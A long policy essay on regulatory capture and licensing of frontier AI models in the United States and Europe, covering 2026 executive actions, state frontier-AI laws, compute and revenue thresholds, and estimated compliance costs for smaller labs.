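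Companies have an advantage in this exchange because their gains are concentrated, while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule keeps a sixth company out of a market with five suppliers and 100 million customers, and customers pay $250 million a year more as a result. Each supplier gains $50 million and can easily justify spending $5 million on lobbyists. Each customer loses $2.50, too little to make it worth finding out about the rule. The sixth company has the most to lose, but it may not yet exist to lobby against the rule.

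Unlike the FAA, the board could reject an airline's new route if the airline failed to show that the public needed the service, and existing airlines could argue that the public did not. Boeing cannot use that argument to block a rival's type certificate. Stigler's theory also does not explain the board's later history well, because in 1978 Congress opened the routes to new airlines even though most of the large ones opposed it.

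AI companies can probably influence a rule most easily through their expertise, since officials rely on their advice. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), in spring 2026 the White House considered a working group of technology executives and officials to design oversight of new models, and briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Those three companies could comment before most of their competitors knew about the plans.

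A draft order from May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its wider release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and the president signed an order with 30. Companies hoping to burden their rivals with slow approval would hardly have lobbied for a shorter review. But the leading companies would have been the first to wait, so the episode does not show what they would want once smaller rivals had to wait too.

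Staff also move between the industry and the government. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, was a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, worked for the AI company Scale AI. An official who came from a company, or hopes to join one, may be more easily persuaded by its view of a problem than by an outsider's. Such careers do not prove favouritism, however, and a government that hired nobody from the industry would depend even more on the companies' advice.

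Companies can also influence the technical standards behind a rule. An established developer on a standards committee could propose a test that its safeguards already pass. The resulting standard could be too strict or too lax. Leland expected an industry to set its own standard too high, which keeps newcomers out, but the light-sport aircraft standard did too little to prevent wing flutter.

### What AI policy experts feared in 2024

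Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study published through the research organisation RAND. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The table shows the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
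|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems get attention) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers, for example through funding) | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These figures are the number of experts who mentioned each channel, so they do not measure how much influence passed through it. The 17 experts also cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy.

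The experts also differed from licensing's critics in their main fear, which was that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. A licence that shut out small developers could fall under the last of these, but the first two involve too little regulation rather than too much.

Later events support the experts' worry. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws after months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. The pressure for a shorter review in May 2026 also supports it. So far, the AI industry's best-documented efforts in Washington have aimed to reduce regulation.

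### When companies ask for regulation

OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and two years later OpenAI helped lead the campaign against state AI laws. A company can want both, because one federal rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. It may also expect regulation to come anyway and prefer to help write it, or it may believe that its products are dangerous.

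These motives are hard to separate, even for the people who have them. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) quotes a commentator, Horowitz, who thought the leading developers were raising alarms for good reasons but also had an economic incentive to advertise how capable their models were. He concluded that the government needed to be able to evaluate the models itself.

Anthropic's position in June 2026 illustrates how hard it is to infer a company's motives from its support for regulation. Four days after the government's restrictions led it to withdraw two models, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted the company as still wanting the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company would want that if it worried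 about catastrophe, wanted protection from another sudden order, or expected its rivals to find the process harder than it did.

Once a licensing proposal is written down, the motive behind it matters less, because the licence would cost smaller rivals the same whether its proposers feared biological weapons or wanted to burden competitors. Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture is therefore a reason to read the company's proposals closely, but they should still be judged on their contents.

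Companies' motives are more useful for predicting what they will do after a law passes. A company that mainly wants protection will probably oppose later changes that make approval cheaper for newcomers, and it will have an incentive to exaggerate how much testing a small competitor's model needs. Critics of regulation, such as Andreessen Horowitz, have interests too. The firm invests in technology start-ups, which would have to pay for any licence that applied to them.

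### How a voluntary review came to work like a licence

De facto licensing is voluntary in law but works as a condition of release. The American version began with concern over Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.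 The developer and officials would choose these partners together. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get access.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials broke its terms. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before adopting it.

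Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, use Mythos 5 or another new model, Fable 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit for records about the government's new role. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

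The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked the power. According to press reports the firm cites, the department acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

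On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive said the company had planned an open launch, and OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step. The department withdrew its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI received clearance for a general release on 8 July and launched GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the preview.

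Government influence over early access then became routine. According to a CNBC story based on two unnamed sources, by mid-July both companies needed official approval for their lists of early customers (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House said participation was voluntary. In July, Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

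The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amounted to a licensing system, because the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. It also accuses the administration of punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The dates fit the first claim better than the second. The voluntary framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it, and the reported trigger was a weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI, however, had seen Anthropic lose two products at ninety minutes' notice, so launching against the government's wishes would have been a large risk.

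### The unpublished framework and the accord

The administration finished its framework around the start of August but decided not to publish it. On 4 August it went through the document with a group of companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported a month later that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. The two reports are compatible if a few small companies attended but most were left out.

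Outsiders know the framework's contents only from press reports, which Protect Democracy summarised in its court filing. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if their advanced capabilities could threaten national security. It apparently does not define either part of that test clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration would review a model for 30 days, during which the developer would keep it in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its own employees' use. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that the plan would leave out open models.

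On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favours stricter regulation, and the R Street Institute, which generally favours less. Their agreement makes it less likely that the complaint is simply an argument for or against AI regulation. The letter did not name any developer already harmed by the secrecy.

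Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, and the Center signed the September letter, so these sources are not independent of each other.

Meanwhile the administration had turned to self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

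The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board-level review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

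The accord burdens only the six companies that signed it, so at first it should slightly help other developers. That could change if Congress, insurers or large customers adopted the signatories' controls as the standard of care. Smaller developers would then have to meet standards that their largest competitors had written for themselves.

### Who gained and who lost

Advance knowledge of the rules helps a developer that can use it to prepare. Suppose the secure environment that the framework requires takes three months to build. A company that saw the document in August could build it while training its next model, then wait only for the 30-day review. A company that learned of the requirement when its model was finished would wait four months, three for construction and one for review. Publishing the document would remove this advantage at almost no cost.

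But few small companies need to prepare at present, because the reported framework leaves out open models and models without advanced capabilities, which are most of what small developers make. Secrecy would mainly hurt a company that was not at the August meeting and has a strong closed model about to reach the frontier. There may be only a handful of such companies, but they are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

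Access to officials is a separate advantage, and publishing the rules would not remove it. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost an average of 24% of their lobbying revenue. The lobbyists knew as much about Congress as before, so clients must have been paying partly for their connection to the senator.

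In the AI cases, Anthropic and OpenAI could reach the officials who were holding up their models, and both resolved the matter within three weeks. A start-up without a Washington office might have taken longer, but this is an inference, because no small developer has publicly described a similar dispute. Access to officials did not protect Anthropic from the original order, which came only weeks after White House officials had briefed its executives on their plans.

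Early customers also gained. A security company that could use Mythos 5 from 26 June had a head start on competitors that were not trusted partners. The government has not said how it chooses partners, so those left out cannot tell what they would have to change to qualify. Early access affects competition less among developers than in the industries that use AI, though a developer whose partners include the biggest banks and utilities may find it easier to keep them as customers.

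Political discretion worked against the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were hurt first because they had the models that worried the government. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers had good reason to try a competitor's product. The June controls therefore exposed Anthropic to competition instead of protecting it, which is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the leading developers get the regulator they want.

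Discretion could still do lasting harm to competition. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months before the Commerce Department acted. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested, though it does not claim that this has happened. That possibility alone gives developers a reason to spend money on political goodwill, which an established company can afford more easily. A newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same risk as Anthropic did, usually with fewer other products to sell while it waited for approval.

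### Safeguards against favouritism

Publishing the criteria is the obvious first step. The September letter accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons. The government would have to withhold the test questions, because developers who had seen them could train a model to pass. It could still publish the capabilities it tests for, the documents it needs, the security conditions and the grounds for refusal. Clear criteria might also save time, as written FDA guidance did for medical devices.

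Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Making the review mandatory would not by itself make it clear, so whether a newcomer could prepare for it would depend on how much the NSA disclosed.

A deadline limits an official's power to harm a company by doing nothing, but how much depends on what happens when time runs out. The limit is strong if the model may then go on sale, because the agency has to find a reason to stop it, and weak if the model stays blocked. However, automatic approval may lead a rushed agency to let dangerous products through. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later,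 though the FDA disputed the data.

Courts can check whether an official had the legal power to act and gave a proper reason, but the June controls show how hard it is to get a ruling in time. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. A developer may also hesitate to sue an agency whose approval it will need for its next model, and a small developer may lack the money to do so.

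American law has a tested way to deal with part of this problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them had to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The board also had to prove its case, and the court had to rule quickly. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include protections drawn from free-speech law, whether or not weights legally count as speech. A rule like the one for films would help small developers most, since the government would have to start the lawsuit. But judges often defer to the government on national security and may not be able to assess classified test results in a few days.

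Another proposal is to have a body outside the president's direct control set the standards. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as frontier models. The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside the industry. An agency with its own researchers would not have to rely on Anthropic or OpenAI to say which tests matter.

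However, a regulator that is independent of the president can still be influenced by the industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent agency whose members served fixed terms, yet it protected the established airlines for forty years. The FAA answers to a cabinet secretary but cannot protect incumbents in that way. A narrow legal mandate may matter more for competition than who appoints the regulator.

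Amodei's proposal would let authorised private evaluators do the testing. If several competed, a developer could avoid a long queue at any one of them, and prices should fall. But developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator. The White House accord has this weakness, because each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the question of who checks the auditors a giant loophole. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter accreditation, but her concern is reasonable.

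An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories in Gujarat that were required to have their pollution audited. Some kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

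The same arrangement would help small AI developers, because an evaluator paid from a central fund would have no reason to treat its biggest client more gently. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would also reduce the burden of fixed testing costs on small developers. The arrangement would be harder to run for AI than in Gujarat, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. Random assignment also needs several evaluators that can test a frontier model, and if only two or three qualified, they could become a bottleneck.

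## Smaller AI labs: size thresholds, exemptions and compliance costs

The three American states that regulate frontier AI reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A legislature can base such an exemption on a compute threshold, a revenue or spending test, or both, and can give companies in the middle lighter duties. Training compute is a fact about the model, while revenue and spending indicate what the developer can afford. Because current laws and proposals combine these tests differently, a lab that is exempt under one may face the full duties under another.

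### Who the rules cover

Anthropic proposes covering developers that pass a compute threshold and either of two financial tests. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has three tiers. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. California, New York and Illinois use identical thresholds.

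| Rule | Training compute | Money test for the fuller duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Bill |
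| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Bill |
| California SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Same as California | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |
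| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | In force |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July. Under the bill, every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to register, write a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. A very large one would have to retain a licensed verification organisation that reports on it at least every six months.

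None of these rules makes a developer wait for approval. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and officials accept it without judging the model. The European Commission has stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. A true licence would add a wait for approval to duties like these, and its drafters would probably use one of the existing thresholds.

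New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, according to JD Supra. The amended law sets the threshold by revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. This exempts a lab with rich investors but few customers from the fuller duties.

### Three invented companies

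Suppose three companies sell AI models in both the United States and Europe. The fine-tuner is a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue. It takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and adapts it for law firms, using another 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The new lab has trained its own model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Last year it spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $30 million. Over three years it spent $2 billion on AI and earned $35 million. The incumbent has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $15 billion a year on AI.

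| Rule | Fine-tuner | New lab | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Exempt | All duties | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably exempt | Lightest duties | All duties |
| California and New York | Exempt | Lightest duties | All duties |
| Illinois | Probably exempt | Lightest duties | All duties |
| EU AI Act | Exempt | All duties | All duties |

Whether a company that fine-tunes an existing model counts as a frontier developer depends on whether it must count the computing power used in the original training. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes later fine-tuning in a model's total, but treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording. The US House of Representatives'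 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) omits the phrase about the company's own use, so a strict regulator might argue that a fine-tuner has "trained" a frontier model. The Illinois definition, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, has the same weakness, and a one-line amendment would fix either text.

The European rule is clearer. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For this start-up, a third would be about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, several hundred times what it used. Companies that adapt other people's models are by far the most common kind of small AI business, and none of these rules is likely to burden them directly.

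The new lab is the harder case. Anthropic's framework covers it because a lab can qualify on either revenue or research spending. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the lab stays in the bottom tier until it has earned another $15 million. In the three states, it would report serious incidents and publish a short report with each model, including details such as the model's release date and intended uses. In Europe, it would have to evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, as the incumbent does. It could argue to the Commission that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but that argument would fail if the lab had reached the frontier.

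The state laws also count affiliates' revenue. If a company with $500 million in revenue bought control of the new lab, the lab would become a large developer. This stops a big company from avoiding the rules by moving its models into a small subsidiary, but makes the lab slightly less attractive to a buyer.

Maximum fines can be a heavier burden on the new lab than the routine duties. The European limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the lab could lose about half its annual revenue, compared with 3% for the incumbent. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, whatever the developer's size. Anthropic favors penalties that rise with global revenue, which is fairer to small companies. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but investors in a small lab have to consider it.

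### How few companies build frontier models

Licensing would apply to a market that is already concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three alone give 2,770, and under American merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The estimate leaves out consumers, among whom the companies rank differently.

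Computing power is a large part of the reason. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Assuming it achieves 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs $140 million. Newer chips lower both costs.

The final training run accounts for only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that most of it went on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. A challenger can save some of that money by copying published methods, but it must still pay for its own failed experiments.

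A start-up can pay for a training run above Europe's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with one ordinary round of investment. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it in the months after April 2026. The threshold no longer singles out frontier models. Anthropic uses the same compute figure but adds a financial test that excludes most smaller developers. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, quoted in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, described the Act's targets as a "handful of companies".

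### What approval would add to a developer's costs

The European Commission has estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). These figures are far too low for a frontier licence, because a frontier developer would have to do much more, such as testing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

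The estimate below covers one year of approval for a developer that releases one or two major models. Every figure is an assumption. Each staff member is assumed to cost $500,000, including benefits and overheads.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff (20 to 60 people) | $10 million | $30 million |
| Computing power for the tests | $5 million | $30 million |
| Independent evaluators and auditors | $2 million | $20 million |
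| Extra security for model weights | $10 million | $100 million |
| Lawyers and documentation staff (10 to 40 people) | $5 million | $20 million |
| Total | $32 million | $200 million |

Security costs have the widest range because they depend on which attackers the regulator wants labs to keep out. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service may require separate buildings, vetted staff and redesigned data centres, and costs much more than keeping out ordinary criminals.

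An approval costing $30 million to $200 million would equal 0.6% to 4% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing. For a developer at Anthropic's research threshold of $1 billion a year, it would take 3% to 20% of the research budget. A developer that had only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier through its spending would be using about $333 million a year, and the approval would take 10% to 60% of that. This heavier burden on smaller developers is a good argument for having tiers, and the bill does not require the full programme from a company that has only just reached the "large" tier.

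The leading developers already bear part of this cost. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, so a new lab could face a larger increase in costs than an incumbent, even if both ended up with identical teams.

Existing disclosure laws probably cost much less than the low estimate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework that covers its practices in general terms. A company that does the minimum can comply with such a law for little more than the cost of a few lawyers. That makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, but it also means that California's experience is weak evidence of what pre-market approval would cost.

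A licence would also delay a model's release. The new lab spends $100 million a month, so during a two-month review of its first major model it would spend $200 million of its investors' money before the model could earn anything. Some of that would pay for useful work on the next model, but a short delay could still cost a company in this position as much as everything in the high column combined.

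### Growing past a threshold

A size threshold can affect companies that are close to it, as it has in France. Many French labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, began to apply when a company reached 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP under realistic assumptions about wages.

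Most of that loss came from productive firms staying too small, rather than from paperwork. Workers they would have hired ended up in less productive firms or without work. Later research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu attributed much of the bunching to firms that under-reported their staff, which would make the real effect on growth smaller.

An AI lab could face a similar choice. Suppose full approval costs a lab $50 million a year once its revenue passes $500 million, and the lab makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would need $700 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did at $500 million. But a lab that doubles its sales every year would grow from $500 million to $700 million in about six months, and its investors would be paying for growth rather than this year's profit, so few such labs would hold their revenue below the threshold.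 The French result applies better to slow-growing companies that sell specialised models.

The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A lab that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could cut it by a tenth and lose very little capability. Regulators would have to rely largely on the lab's own count, as the French authorities did with staff numbers. Such avoidance does little harm to competition unless the lab also keeps its later models below the threshold and so gives up trying to catch the leaders.

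For a challenger that keeps growing, the timing of the duties matters more. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab whose revenue rose from $250 million in 2026 to $750 million in 2027 would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, and Illinois would require it to have an auditor 90 days later, at the end of March. If it passed $500 million in September, it would have about six months' warning of the auditor deadline. The FRONTIER Act's test would apply on the first day of every month and cover the previous 36 months, so a lab that qualified on 1 June would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor by 30 August.

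Full approval would cost the challenger, with $750 million in revenue, an estimated 4% to 27% of its sales, while the incumbent, with $20 billion, would pay at most 1%. The challenger would have to pay in the same year it was trying to win the incumbent's customers, and probably while it was still losing money. A legislature could reduce the burden by phasing in the duties over two or three years, or by capping approval charges at a fixed share of revenue. Under a 1% cap, the challenger would owe $7.5 million, and someone else would have to pay for the rest of the tests.

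### Exempt companies whose customers want a certificate

An exemption saves a developer money only if its customers don't demand the same compliance anyway. A bank that buys a model may ask every supplier for an audit report, because the bank's own regulator may ask for one later. Airia expects the duties in the Illinois law to reach other companies through contracts and procurement, though it sells software for managing AI compliance and would profit if they did. Davis Wright Tremaine, which doesn't sell such software, makes a related point. Its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws together have created a de facto national standard for frontier developers. Buyers who are used to getting the same documents from OpenAI and Google may come to expect them from every developer.

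Public registers could add to this. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal list. A purchasing department might treat such a list as a set of approved suppliers, although a company gets onto it by being large, filing a form and paying a fee. A small lab would be left off because it is exempt.

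There is little evidence yet on how often buyers demand certificates from exempt labs. When European privacy law made websites more cautious, they dropped smaller suppliers, but most of the effect faded within months. If demand for certificates develops, exempt labs will need a way to get them. A regulator could let small developers volunteer for the official tests and take only the ones their customers care about. A lab that sold to banks might then buy a security audit for a few million dollars and skip the other tests, though it would still pay more than the exemption was meant to require.

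### Cheap models that may be dangerous

Exempting small developers is safe only as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. The cost of reaching the frontier has been rising, while the cost of matching any given model has been falling. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

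If both trends continued for three years, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $140 million today to about $1.9 billion. Matching today's model would then cost roughly $6 million and take about one twenty-third of the original computing power. That is 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below every compute threshold in the table, including Europe's.

V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading closed models of the time. Its final training run used roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek put the rental cost of that run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments and staff.

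Distillation makes copying even cheaper. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger model's answers, and so avoids much of the work of discovering those answers. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That change spared small developers a burden, but it also removed the only provision in these American laws aimed at models that gain expensively developed abilities at low cost.

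California's legislature warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act is less flexible, because officials could raise its compute and money thresholds but not lower them, and states could not impose new duties of their own on frontier safety. Its emergency power to suspend a dangerous model applies to developers of every size, which is a sensible way to spare smaller companies paperwork while still allowing officials to stop them. But the power covers only models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

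Simply lowering the threshold would make it much harder for new developers to enter the market. A threshold of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover developers that had spent about $6 million on training, and even the low estimate of the cost of approval is five times that. Most of their models would be harmless. A regulator that relies on size alone has to choose between missing some dangerous models and burdening many safe ones, and this tradeoff gets worse as training gets cheaper.

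### Testing for capability instead of size

Regulators could instead cover models based on what they can do. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The EU already partly does this. The Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

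Under a capability trigger, someone must test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it, a cost that a compute threshold avoids. Screening could reduce that cost. Suppose 100 small models appear in a year, a quick screening test costs $50,000 and a full evaluation costs $5 million. Fully evaluating every model would cost $500 million, while screening them all and fully evaluating the five that looked worrying would cost $30 million. The saving depends on a screening test that rarely misses a dangerous model, and a developer may add abilities after the test by giving the model new tools or further training.

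Small companies also lose some certainty when a model's capabilities determine which duties apply. SB 53 requires California's officials to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it. A lab can calculate its compute in advance, but it often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. An investor might worry that a $10 million project would end up costing $40 million. That worry would be smaller if only the four risks in Anthropic's framework could trigger the full duties, since a lab building a model to summarise contracts has little reason to expect it to pose a biological weapons risk.

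Combining a compute threshold with a screening test seems better than using either alone. Developers above a high threshold would automatically go through full evaluation, and the rest would be screened to determine whether they needed it too. This would work for small labs only if they did not have to pay for the screening.

### Shared tests and public money

A public testing centre could spread the fixed cost of building a test over every developer that uses it. A small lab would bring its model, and the centre would supply the specialists, secure computers and classified questions. Europe is moving partly in this direction with regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. A proposal described by the Council of the EU would expand their use and have the Commission's AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox from 2028. But these sandboxes mainly help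 companies that build AI into other products, and 2028 is a long way off for a lab that replaces its models every few months.

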